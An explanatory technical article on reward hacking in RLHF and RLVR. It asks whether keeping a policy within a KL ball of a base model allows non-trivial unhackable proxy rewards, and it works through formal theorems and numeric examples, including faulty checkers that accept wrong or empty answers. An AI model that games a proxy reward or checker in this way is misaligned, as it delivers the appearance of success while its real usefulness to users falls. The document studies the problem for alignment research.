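# Does keeping a policy within a KL ball of a pretrained model make unhackable rewards possible?

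## Proxy rewards, policy sets and distance from a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error: a reward function scores the system's actions, and an optimiser makes higher-scoring actions more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the scores rise but performance on the designer's intended goal falls. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Developers of language models usually guard against reward hacking by keeping the trained model statistically close to the model that training started from, with closeness usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Whether this can rule out hacking, rather than only make it rarer, depends on how hacking and closeness are defined.

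A policy gives a probability to each action in each state. For a language model, an action is either the next token (a word or a piece of one) or a whole answer. KL divergence measures how far a policy is from the base policy, which is a pretrained model or, more often, a pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

### Why training uses a proxy

The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants. Nobody knows how to write this function down for a chatbot, so training optimises a proxy reward instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the proxy.

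Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the gap between the two rewards as built in. Even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how well the chatbot serves its users. Language models trained this way have learned to write long, confident answers that score well but help no more than shorter ones, or to repeat rare tokens that raise the score. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Here the model improves at the proxy on new prompts too, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of how well the model serves users.

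### Hackable and unhackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, meaning the average total reward the policy earns. Each reward function has its own J, so let J₁ belong to the proxy and J₂ to the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ with

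J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If Π contains no such two policies, the pair is unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so a move that raises one reward and leaves the other unchanged does not count as hacking. The definition is also symmetric, so swapping the proxy and the true reward never changes whether the pair is hackable.

Two kinds of reward pair are always unhackable. In the first, one of the rewards is trivial on Π, meaning that it gives every policy in Π the same J. In the second, the two rewards are equivalent on Π, meaning that they rank all the policies in Π identically, ties included. Neither kind is much use to a designer. A trivial proxy gives the optimiser nothing to improve, and an equivalent proxy already contains the full ranking that the designer could not write down. A designer would like a proxy between these extremes, one that omits some of the distinctions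 in the true reward but never reverses its ranking of any two policies.

A cleaning robot example from the same paper shows that such proxies can exist. The robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, so there are eight policies. The true reward is one point per clean room. Suppose the proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. A policy that beats another on this proxy cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms. At worst, it skips the kitchen while the other policy cleans it, which loses one point of true reward and produces a tie, so the pair of rewards is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen by one point to zero on the proxy but loses by one point to two on the true reward.

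The first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, because this enlarges the policy set without changing either reward function. One policy cleans only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another cleans the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen always, for a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Hackability, triviality and equivalence all depend on the policy set, so it makes no sense to call a proxy unhackable without naming the set.

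Unhackability is easier to achieve on a smaller set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for a repaired proxy, and proves that the proxy and the true reward are unhackable on that set.

A single pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if the loss of true reward is tiny and training is unlikely to come near either policy. Skalse and colleagues concede that this standard is "arguably too strict" and note that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. They make no assumption about the route an optimiser takes through the policy set, because they consider optimisation in deep reinforcement learning poorly understood and its results erratic.

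### Two descriptions of a language model

These definitions come from the theory of Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. Text generation fits the theory in two ways.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out the token description in detail. A state is a prefix, which consists of the prompt and all the tokens so far, and an action is the next token from a fixed vocabulary. The environment only appends the token to the prefix, and the episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token. A limit on length makes the number of states finite, which matters because Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions. The number is still very large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4699 different sequences of 1,000 tokens.

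In the whole-answer description, the prompt is the only state and the complete answer is a single action. Lambert mostly presents RLHF this way, because the reward model scores the answer as a whole and the answer does not determine the next prompt. Rewards are also usually not discounted, meaning that later rewards are not given less weight. The description fits agents that call tools over many steps less well, because they receive outside responses during the episode.

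Visit counts connect the two descriptions. The visit count F(s, a) of a policy is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Multiply each count by the reward for that state and action, add everything up, and the result is the expected reward:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a).

One can think of the reward function as a price list, the visit counts as quantities and J as the bill. J is therefore linear in the visit counts. If the counts of one policy lie exactly halfway between the counts of two others, its J lies halfway between theirs, and this holds for every reward function at once. (Normalised so that they sum to one, visit counts go by the name of occupancy measure.)

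For text the counts take a simple form. Each new token makes the prefix longer, so no prefix can occur twice in one answer. Without discounting, the count for a prefix and a token is just the probability that generation passes through that prefix and then picks that token, and the count for the last step of an answer is the probability of the entire answer. If the reward arrives only at the end, the sum for a prompt x collapses to

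J(π) = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y),

where y runs over the possible answers. This is an average of the answer rewards, weighted by how often the policy gives each answer. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) states the definition of hackability for language models with this J, averaged over prompts.

The expected proxy reward J is linear in answer probabilities and in visit counts, but not necessarily in the probabilities of single tokens. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then J is 1.7. Moving 0.1 of probability from the first answer to the third adds 0.2 to J, whatever the starting probabilities. But an answer's probability is a product of token probabilities, so raising both tokens of a two-token answer from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the answer's probability from 0.25 to 0.36.

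### KL divergence and the KL ball

The KL divergence of a policy π from the base policy π₀, for a given prompt, is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the base policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Training moves both probabilities to 0.5. The divergence of the trained policy from the base policy is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.294 + 0.805, or about 0.51 nats. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.37 nats. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although practitioners often call it one.

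RLHF normally measures KL divergence in the direction that weights answers by their probability under the trained policy. This is easy to estimate by sampling answers from the model in training and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the two models. This direction also heavily penalizes putting a lot of probability on answers the base policy hardly ever gives. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that, without discounting, the divergence over whole answers equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A model that drifts by an average of 0.05 nats per token over a 200-token answer therefore ends up 10 nats from its base.

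A KL ball is the set of all policies whose divergence from the base policy is at most a fixed number of nats. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines it this way for a single prompt; with many prompts, one can limit the average divergence. In the two-answer example, a ball of 0.5 nats contains every policy that gives B with probability at most about 0.495. A policy that never gives B is inside the ball, 0.11 nats from the base, while a policy that always gives B is 2.3 nats away and well outside.

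### A limit and a penalty

Under a hard KL limit, the optimiser maximises the proxy reward over policies inside the ball. Most RLHF implementations instead subtract a KL penalty from the reward and maximise J₁(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where β is the penalty per nat. This objective allows any policy, but the penalty grows with the policy's KL divergence from π₀.

Gölz and colleagues prove that optimising with a KL penalty and optimising within a KL ball correspond. If the best policy under a penalty has a KL divergence of 8 nats from the pretrained model, it is also the best policy in the 8-nat ball. Any policy in that ball with a higher proxy reward would have no larger penalty, so its penalised reward would be higher too, which is impossible. Conversely, for every ball there is a penalty weight under which the best policy in the ball is also optimal. The proof of this converse uses the convexity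 of the ball and a standard duality argument.

The correspondence applies to exact optima among all possible policies, and a designer who fixes β does not know in advance how large the divergence will be. If proxy rewards are bounded, though, every policy that does at least as well as the base policy on the penalised objective lies inside some KL ball. The base policy has zero penalty, so such a policy must gain at least β · KL in proxy reward. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gain cannot exceed 1 and the divergence cannot exceed 1/β, which is 20 nats for a β of 0.05. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) mentions that trainers often adjust β during a run to hold the divergence near a target, which can further blur the distinction between a penalty and a fixed ball.

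### Full support

A policy has full support if it gives every possible action or answer a probability above zero. The KL formula divides by the base policy's probabilities, so if the base policy gives an answer probability zero, any policy that does give that answer has an infinite KL divergence from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the penalised objective therefore excludes such answers, and a hard KL limit excludes them too. If the base policy has full support, a policy can give any answer with a finite KL divergence.

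Language models have full support, meaning they give every answer within the length limit a probability above zero. At each step, the network computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step, and so does every complete answer, though that probability may be extremely small. A sampling rule that discards all but the most likely tokens removes full support, but the rule is not part of the model's own distribution.

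### Four answers about the KL ball

Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable reward pairs that are neither trivial nor equivalent exist for some restricted policy sets, including finite ones, but not for the set of all policies. They conclude that designers who optimise rewards must in practice prevent hacking by either limiting the set of possible policies or controlling the optimisation. A KL limit looks like a way to limit the policy set. It excludes almost everything a language model could conceivably do and keeps only policies close to a model whose behaviour people have already examined, so it might make useful unhackable proxies possible.

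One answer is no, because a KL ball around a full-support base policy contains an open subset, which is a region where any policy can change slightly in any direction and stay inside. On any set with such a region, the only unhackable pairs of rewards are trivial or equivalent. One reply is that a real network has a fixed number of parameters and can reach only a thin part of the ball, so a theorem about the whole ball need not apply to it. Another is that only the policies along the path of training matter, since nobody will deploy the rest. A third is that hacking remains possible inside the ball, but the KL limit caps the harm it can do.

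## The argument that no KL ball is restricted enough

Skalse and colleagues prove in their paper's first theorem that if two reward functions are unhackable on a policy set that contains an open subset, and neither is trivial on that set, then they are equivalent on it. A KL ball of any positive radius around a full-support base policy contains an open subset, so the theorem applies to it. A designer who trains inside the ball therefore has no more unhackable proxies to choose from than one who trains with no limit. Joar Skalse has since made this connection himself, counting policies "sufficiently close to a given base policy" among those the theorem covers.

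### A hack that costs 0.0017 nats

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The true reward and the proxy both rank the first answer highest, but they disagree about which of the other two is better.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Base policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| New policy | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

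Under the base policy, the expected proxy reward is 0.65 and the expected true reward is 0.60. The new policy moves 0.02 of probability from the third answer to the second. This raises the proxy reward to 0.66 and lowers the true reward to 0.59, though the KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.0017 nats. A designer who checked the proxy on answers sampled from the base policy would see little to worry about, because the two rewards have a correlation of about 0.65 on those answers.

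Shrinking the ball reduces the true reward that the hack can lose, but never to zero. Moving a small probability δ from the third answer to the second raises the proxy by δ/2 and lowers the true reward by δ/2, and the resulting KL divergence is roughly 4.2δ² nats. A ball of 0.0001 nats still allows a shift of 0.004, which has a KL divergence of about 0.00007 nats.

### Every KL ball contains an open subset

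The divergence of the base policy from itself is zero. If the base has full support, policies very close to it also have a very small divergence, whichever direction they lie in. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, derive a bound that makes this precise:

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ ‖π − π₀‖² / m.

Here ‖π − π₀‖² is the squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences in probability, and m is the smallest probability the base gives to any answer.

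The proof is short. KL divergence is an average of the logarithms ln(π/π₀), weighted by π. The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality), so exp(KL) is at most Σ π²/π₀. That sum equals 1 + χ², where

χ² = Σ (π − π₀)² / π₀

is the chi-squared divergence. Since ln(1 + χ²) is at most χ², the KL divergence is at most χ² too. Replacing every denominator in χ² by m can only make the sum larger, and this gives the bound. In the three-answer example the squared distance is 0.0008 and m is 0.2, so the bound is 0.004 nats, a little over twice the actual divergence.

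A KL ball with a radius of ε nats therefore includes every policy whose Euclidean distance from the base is less than √(εm). The full-support policies among these form an open subset. If the base gives some answer probability zero, then m is zero and the bound gives no such region.

For a language model, m is extremely small. If the rarest answer has a base probability of 10^−5000, the bound guarantees that a 10-nat ball contains a round region with a radius of about 10^−2500. This is enough for the theorem, which requires only that the region have some size. But this radius makes the ball look tighter than it is, because the rarest answer sets the bound, while a policy can shift probability between common answers with as little KL divergence as in the example.

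The argument holds for either direction of the KL divergence. RLHF normally uses the reverse KL, but *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses a family of alternatives that includes the forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π). *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a forward penalty because its training answers all come from a fixed reference policy. For the forward KL, the smallest probability under the new policy replaces m in the bound. A policy within a distance of m/2 of the base gives every answer a probability of at least m/2, so its forward KL is at most 2‖π − π₀‖²/m. In the three-answer example, the forward KL is also 0.0017 nats. *Relative Entropy under Ordered Chi-Squared Constraints* (2026) shows more generally that if the chi-squared divergence in one direction goes to zero and the other stays bounded, the KL divergences in both directions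 go to zero.

How the designer spreads the limit over prompts doesn't matter either. If the limit applies to each prompt separately, each prompt has its own small region around the base, and for a finite number of prompts these regions combine into one open subset. A limit on the average is looser, because any policy that meets the limit on every prompt also meets it on average. The same holds for tokens. If answers have at most T tokens and every next-token distribution stays within ε/T nats of the base, the divergence over whole answers is at most ε.

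### A short proof for whole answers

When a complete answer counts as a single action, J is linear in the answer probabilities and the impossibility result needs only some elementary geometry. Take one prompt. A change of policy is a list d of numbers, one per answer, which sum to zero because probabilities must still sum to one. It changes the expected reward by Σ d(y) · R(y). Adding a constant to a reward has no effect on this sum, so subtract from each reward function its plain average over the answers. Call the results a for the proxy and b for the true reward, and think of them as arrows with lengths |a| and |b|. If neither reward is trivial, neither arrow has length zero. Now choose

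d = a/|a| − b/|b|.

If θ is the angle between the arrows, moving along d raises the proxy at a rate of |a|(1 − cos θ) and lowers the true reward at a rate of |b|(1 − cos θ). So if θ is not zero, the policy π₀ + t·d scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than the base policy, for any t > 0 small enough to keep all probabilities positive. By Sason and Verdú's bound, its divergence from the base policy is at most 4t²/m, so a small enough t puts it inside any given KL ball.

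In the three-answer example, a is (0.5, 0, −0.5) and b is (0.5, −0.5, 0). The difference a − b points along (0, 1, −1), which shifts probability from the third answer to the second. The angle between a and b is 60 degrees, but an angle of one degree would also make the pair hackable. The pair is unhackable only if a and b point in exactly the same direction, and then the two rewards rank every policy identically.

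### The theorem for actions over many steps

This proof does not apply directly to agents that act over many steps, because their J is linear in visit counts but not in action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent in a hallway that can go left or right. Averaging the visit counts of "always left" and "always right" gives an agent that picks a direction at random and sticks to it, whereas averaging their action probabilities gives an agent that chooses afresh at every step. An open subset of policies is a region of action probabilities, so extending the proof requires first showing that this region corresponds to an open region of visit counts.

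Their Lemma 1 establishes this, and also that the map from policies to visit counts has a continuous inverse on the open set. The proof first shows that no two policies in an open set have the same visit counts. An open set contains only full-support policies, because an action's probability cannot be lowered if it is already zero. A full-support policy reaches every reachable state, so its total visit count w(s) at each such state s is positive. Dividing F(s, a) by w(s) then recovers the policy: π(a | s) = F(s, a) / w(s).

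The proof then compares dimensions. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, because in each state the last probability follows from the others. Visit counts have |S||A| entries, but they satisfy one equation per state, in which visits to the state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. This also leaves |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers. (Skalse and colleagues get the same total with an argument that needs a discount factor below one. Counting equations also works for undiscounted text, because the visits to a prefix equal the count for the token that produced it.) Visit counts also vary continuously with the policy. The lemma then follows from invariance of domain, a theorem from topology: if a continuous map between spaces of the same dimension never sends two points of an open region to the same place, it maps open regions to open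 regions.

The rest of the argument uses visit counts, because J₁ and J₂ are both linear in them. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Let π and π′ be any two policies in the set with the same proxy reward. The aim is to show that they also have the same true reward. They may lie far from the open subset, so pick a policy inside it and draw straight lines from its visit counts to those of π and π′. Take the point a fraction δ of the way along each line. If δ is small enough, both points are still in the open region, and by Lemma 1 there are policies σ and σ′ in the subset with those visit counts. By linearity, the difference in J between σ and σ′ is δ times the difference between π and π′ for any reward function, so σ and σ′ also have the same proxy reward.

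The visit counts that tie with σ on the proxy form a flat surface through σ, and those that tie with it on the true reward form another. If these surfaces were different, they would cross at σ and leave a wedge in which the proxy is higher than at σ and the true reward is lower. The wedge reaches σ, so some policy in the open subset would have visit counts inside it, and the pair of rewards would be hackable. For unhackable rewards, the surfaces must therefore coincide. Since σ′ lies on the first surface, it also lies on the second, so σ and σ′ tie on the true reward. By linearity again, so do π and π′.

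The same argument with the two rewards swapped shows that policies that tie on the true reward also tie on the proxy. So if π beats π′ on the proxy, the two cannot tie on the true reward. Unhackability rules out π′ beating π on the true reward, so π must beat π′ there too. The rewards are therefore equivalent on the entire policy set, even though the only hacks considered in the proof are inside the open subset.

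### Why linearity matters

The theorem would be false if J could be any function. Skalse's counterexample uses ReLU(x), which is the larger of x and zero, and tanh(x), an S-shaped curve that rises everywhere. No two numbers x and y satisfy both ReLU(x) > ReLU(y) and tanh(x) < tanh(y), so the pair is unhackable on the whole real line, which is an open set. Neither function is constant, and they are not equivalent, because ReLU gives all negative numbers the same value and tanh does not.

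ReLU can omit these distinctions because it is flat on one side of zero and sloped on the other. A linear function cannot, because if a change in visit counts leaves J the same in one place, it leaves J the same everywhere.

Building the flat part into the rewards for individual outcomes instead, for example by rounding them, does not work, as Skalse and colleagues show with a step function. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, which the proxy rounds to 0, 1 and 1. The proxy never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. But a policy that picks the first and third outcomes with equal probability has an expected reward of 0.5 on both measures, while a policy that always picks the second outcome gets 1 on the proxy and only 0.3 on the true reward. A proxy of 0, 0.9 and 1 ranks all three outcomes in the correct order and has the same problem. The proxy must therefore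 get the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes right, as well as their order.

### A second proof, from gradients

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) contains another proof, developed for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. In that setting, a policy can look better than another under the learned model but be worse in reality. Expected reward is not linear in the learned model, so the argument from flat surfaces does not work there. The new proof instead uses the fact that J is a rational function (a ratio of two polynomials) of the action probabilities. This holds because the state values solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients come from the policy.

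The paper's local inversion lemma applies to a policy in an open set from which some direction v raises J₁ and lowers J₂. A small step along v leads to a policy with a higher J₁ and a lower J₂ than a small step the opposite way, so the pair J₁, J₂ is hackable. The gradient of J at a policy is the direction in which J rises fastest. A suitable v exists whenever the gradients of J₁ and J₂ are both nonzero and point in different directions. If they point in opposite directions, v can be the gradient of J₁. If they are not parallel, solving two linear equations gives a v along which J₁ rises at rate 1 and J₂ falls at rate 1.

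In the remaining case the gradients point the same way wherever both are nonzero in the open subset. The global equivalence lemma shows that J₁ and J₂ then rank all policies identically. The proof has several steps:

1. A rational function that is zero throughout an open region is zero wherever it is defined. The gradients are therefore parallel at every full-support policy, not only in the subset.
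2. For non-trivial rewards neither gradient is ever zero at a full-support policy, so the ratio between the two gradients never changes sign and stays positive.
3. Any two full-support policies with the same J₁ are connected by a path along which J₁ is constant. The path runs at right angles to the gradient of J₁, and therefore to the gradient of J₂, so J₂ is constant along it too.
4. J₂ therefore depends only on J₁, and it increases with J₁ because the ratio is positive. Continuity extends this to policies without full support.

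The two proofs are not fully independent, since the second uses Lemma 1 to show that the gradients are never zero and that the connecting paths exist. But the second proof shows more about where the hacks are. If two non-trivial rewards are not equivalent, their gradients point in different directions at every full-support policy, so from any such policy, including the base policy, some small step raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

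### What an unhackable proxy must look like

For a single prompt, the short proof leaves only one kind of non-trivial unhackable proxy, a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant. Applying the same argument to many prompts at once gives

R₁(x, y) = k · R₂(x, y) + c(x), with k > 0,

where R₁ is the proxy, R₂ is the true reward, x is the prompt and y is the answer. The offset c(x) may vary from prompt to prompt because a policy does not choose its prompts. Adding ten points to every answer to one prompt raises the J of all policies by the same amount.

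The multiple k must be the same for all prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the proxy is twice the true reward on the first prompt and equal to it on the second. If a policy change raises the true reward by 0.02 on the first prompt and lowers it by 0.03 on the second, the average true reward falls by 0.005. The proxy rises by 0.04 on the first prompt and falls by 0.03 on the second, so its average rises by 0.005. A separate KL limit for each prompt does not prevent this, since both changes can be arbitrarily small.

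For general environments, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) explains that this changes the total reward of an episode only by the potential of its initial state. In text generation the initial state is the prompt, so potential shaping amounts to the offset c(x). A proxy can also include rewards partway through an answer, as long as the rewards for later tokens cancel them. S′-redistribution changes how a reward depends on the next state without changing its average. For text, it allows no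 further differences between rewards, because the prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next state.

The radius of the KL ball does not appear in the formula for R₁, so a proxy is unhackable in a ball of 0.001 nats if and only if it is unhackable on the set of all policies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes omit the KL penalty. By the strict definition, omitting it does not make any unhackable proxy hackable.

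The formula also means that a reward can't leave out things people value and remain unhackable. A designer might want to reward a coding assistant only for working code, and count on the KL limit to preserve everything else that people value in its behaviour. Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for a narrow task is always hackable with respect to a reward that expresses broad human values. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, and validating the policy before deployment.

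### A checker that accepts one wrong answer

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies the definition of hackability to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, an automated checker compares each answer with a known solution or runs the submitted code against tests, and an accepted answer earns a reward of 1. The proxy is the probability that the checker accepts the answer, and the true reward is the probability that the answer is correct.

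Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, except that it accepts one wrong answer to one prompt. On that prompt, the right answer earns 1 from both rewards, and a rejected wrong answer earns 0 from both. The formula then requires k = 1 and c(x) = 0, so the accepted wrong answer should earn 0 from the checker. Because it earns 1 instead, the checker is hackable in every KL ball.

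If the base policy gives the right answer with probability 0.6, the accepted wrong answer with probability 0.1 and rejected answers with probability 0.3, then changing these to 0.59, 0.12 and 0.29 raises the acceptance rate from 0.70 to 0.71 and lowers correctness from 0.60 to 0.59. The KL divergence of this hack from the base policy is about 0.002 nats.

Real checkers make many such mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies of faulty checkers, describes an automated judge for which 88% of the wrong answers it accepted were empty outputs. Five of the ten training runs that used this judge collapsed.

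Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The record would be the same if the correct answers were wrong and the accepted wrong answers were correct, so a correction that helps in one case would do harm in the other. They apply this result to regularisation, which includes the KL penalty. A KL penalty depends on how likely each answer is under the two policies, and those probabilities don't show which accepted answers are correct.

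### Policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic

Skalse and colleagues draw two corollaries from their theorem. Corollary 1 covers the set of all policies. Because the full-support policies form an open subset of this set, the only unhackable pairs of reward functions on it are trivial or equivalent.

Corollary 2 covers two restrictions that look more promising. For one, a designer might consider only policies that do well on the proxy, on the grounds that a competent optimiser will end up at one of them. The policies within any positive margin of the optimum still include an open subset. If an optimal policy is changed to choose at random a tiny fraction of the time, it loses very little reward, and so do all the policies close to it.

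The other restriction is to nearly deterministic policies, which in every state take some action with probability at least δ, where δ is below 1. If δ = 0.99, for example, a policy that takes one action in each state with probability 0.995 can change slightly in any direction and still qualify. (The published proof mixes a deterministic policy with a share ε of random choice and sets ε above δ. It should set ε below 1 − δ, but the result still holds.) *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reaches the same conclusion about both kinds of set.

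Combining restrictions does not help either. Suppose we allow only the policies in a KL ball whose proxy reward is within some margin of the best in the ball. Mixing the best policy with a little of the base policy gives a policy strictly inside the ball with almost the same proxy reward. All policies close enough to this mixture satisfy both conditions, so the theorem still applies. It applies to any restriction that leaves the policy set with some volume.

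### How much the strict definition proves

Skalse and colleagues worry that their definition may be too strict, mainly because it is symmetric. A policy with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward makes a pair of reward functions hackable, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find that policy. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes that could in principle solve climate change. They make an exception for simple behaviours of this kind, because an agent may learn one early in training, leading the designer to trust the proxy, and then lose it as optimisation continues.

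Skalse and colleagues suggest two ways to relax the definition. The first is to count a reversal only if true reward falls by more than some threshold, and the second is to weight reversals by how likely an optimiser is to encounter them. With a threshold of 0.05, the shift from 0.60 to 0.59 in the three-answer example would no longer count. That example is also harmless under unlimited optimisation, because maximising the proxy means always giving the first answer, which is also the best answer under the true reward.

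A small experiment shows that training on a hackable reward can either raise or lower true accuracy. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer to each problem. The model could give only 100 different answers, so they could compute its probabilities exactly. The checker fails the test for an unhackable proxy on every problem. Even so, when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training raised true accuracy from about 0.44 to 0.97. When all the problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, accuracy rose to 0.84. With the same checker as in the first setting but a higher learning rate of 0.01, training lowered accuracy to 0.275.

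## Finite policy sets, where unhackable pairs do exist

A finite set of policies has no volume, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for finite sets, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with respect to that reward but not equivalent to it. The set of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, is finite whenever there are finitely many states and actions. Language models may seem to form finite policy sets too, if only because computers store their weights with limited precision.

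### Turning a reward until two policies tie

The proof gradually changes the true reward R into its negative, −R. This reverses every strict ranking, so each pair of policies that R ranks strictly must tie at some point along the way. A finite set has finitely many such pairs, so there is a first point at which one or more of them tie. No strict ranking has reversed by then, so the reward at that point is unhackable with respect to R. It is not equivalent to R, because it ties two policies that R ranks strictly.

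The cleaning robot illustrates the proof. Its true reward of one point per clean room is (1, 1, 1), in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen. Lowering the kitchen's reward by any amount makes the kitchen worth less than the attic, but the definition allows this because it only breaks a tie. The first strict rankings to become ties are those between policies that differ only in whether the robot cleans the kitchen. This happens when the kitchen's reward reaches 0, which gives the proxy (1, 1, 0). At −0.1, the robot would score higher on the proxy by skipping the kitchen, so the pair would be hackable.

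Grouping the eight deterministic policies by proxy reward shows how narrowly (1, 1, 0) avoids being hackable.

| Proxy reward | Rooms cleaned | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, or the kitchen only | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | attic or bedroom, without or with the kitchen | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | attic and bedroom, without or with the kitchen | 2 or 3 |

The ranges of true reward in neighbouring rows touch but do not overlap, so even a small change in the true rewards can make the pair hackable. If the kitchen were really worth 1.01 points, cleaning only the kitchen would earn more true reward than cleaning only the attic, but less proxy reward.

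A designer might also give every room the same reward, even though some matter more than others. The proxy (1, 1, 1) is unhackable if the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2), but not if it is (1, 1.5, 3), because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the attic and bedroom together. Skalse and colleagues find no simple rule for which details a designer can safely omit, even for this robot. Their only test is whether the two rewards ever rank two sets of rooms in opposite order.

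The route from R to −R must avoid trivial rewards, since stopping at one would give a useless proxy. Lowering all three of the robot's rewards together from 1 to −1 fails because it passes through (0, 0, 0), where all eight policies tie. Lowering the kitchen's reward to −1 first, then the bedroom's, then the attic's, avoids that point.

### A missing condition

Such a detour does not always exist. Skalse and colleagues require only that at least two of the policies have different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this is not enough. If the visit counts all lie on one line, every pair of rewards that is neither trivial nor equivalent is hackable.

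If the set contains only two policies, a non-trivial proxy has to rank one above the other. If the true reward is also non-trivial, the proxy either matches the true reward's ranking or reverses it.

More policies make no difference if they all lie on the same line. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and three policies give A with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If p is the probability of A, then

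J(π) = R(B) + p · (R(A) − R(B)).

The order of the three policies depends only on which answer has the higher reward. If the reward is changed continuously into its negative, all three pairs of policies tie at the same point, where R(A) = R(B), and the reward is then trivial.

The original proof miscounts dimensions. A reward is trivial when it assigns zero to every difference between two policies' visit counts. Two policies have only one such difference, so the trivial rewards satisfy one equation and separate R from −R, as a plane divides a room. Three policies whose visit counts do not lie on a line give two independent equations. The trivial rewards are then like a wire stretched across the room, and a path from R to −R can go around it.

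The correction excludes few sets that anyone would care about. It excludes all sets of two policies and any set of policies for a single prompt with only two possible answers.

### Simplifications

Besides omitting distinctions, the robot's proxy (1, 1, 0) prefers cleaning only the attic to cleaning only the kitchen, which the true reward values equally. Skalse and colleagues define a stricter relation, called simplification, that does not allow this. One reward simplifies another if it keeps all of the other's ties, turns at least one of the other's strict rankings into a tie, and reverses none.

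A simplification of a simplification is also a simplification of the original reward, so a designer can check a series of simplifications one step at a time. Unhackability is not transitive. On the eight deterministic policies, the rewards (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) are unhackable, and so are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) are hackable.

Skalse and colleagues explore simplification with an agent that moves between two states, left and right. The agent starts in either state with equal probability and at each step chooses which state to be in next. The discount factor is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always go left, always go right, stay, and switch. These policies have 24 possible strict orderings, but a computer search found that reward functions can produce only 12 of them.

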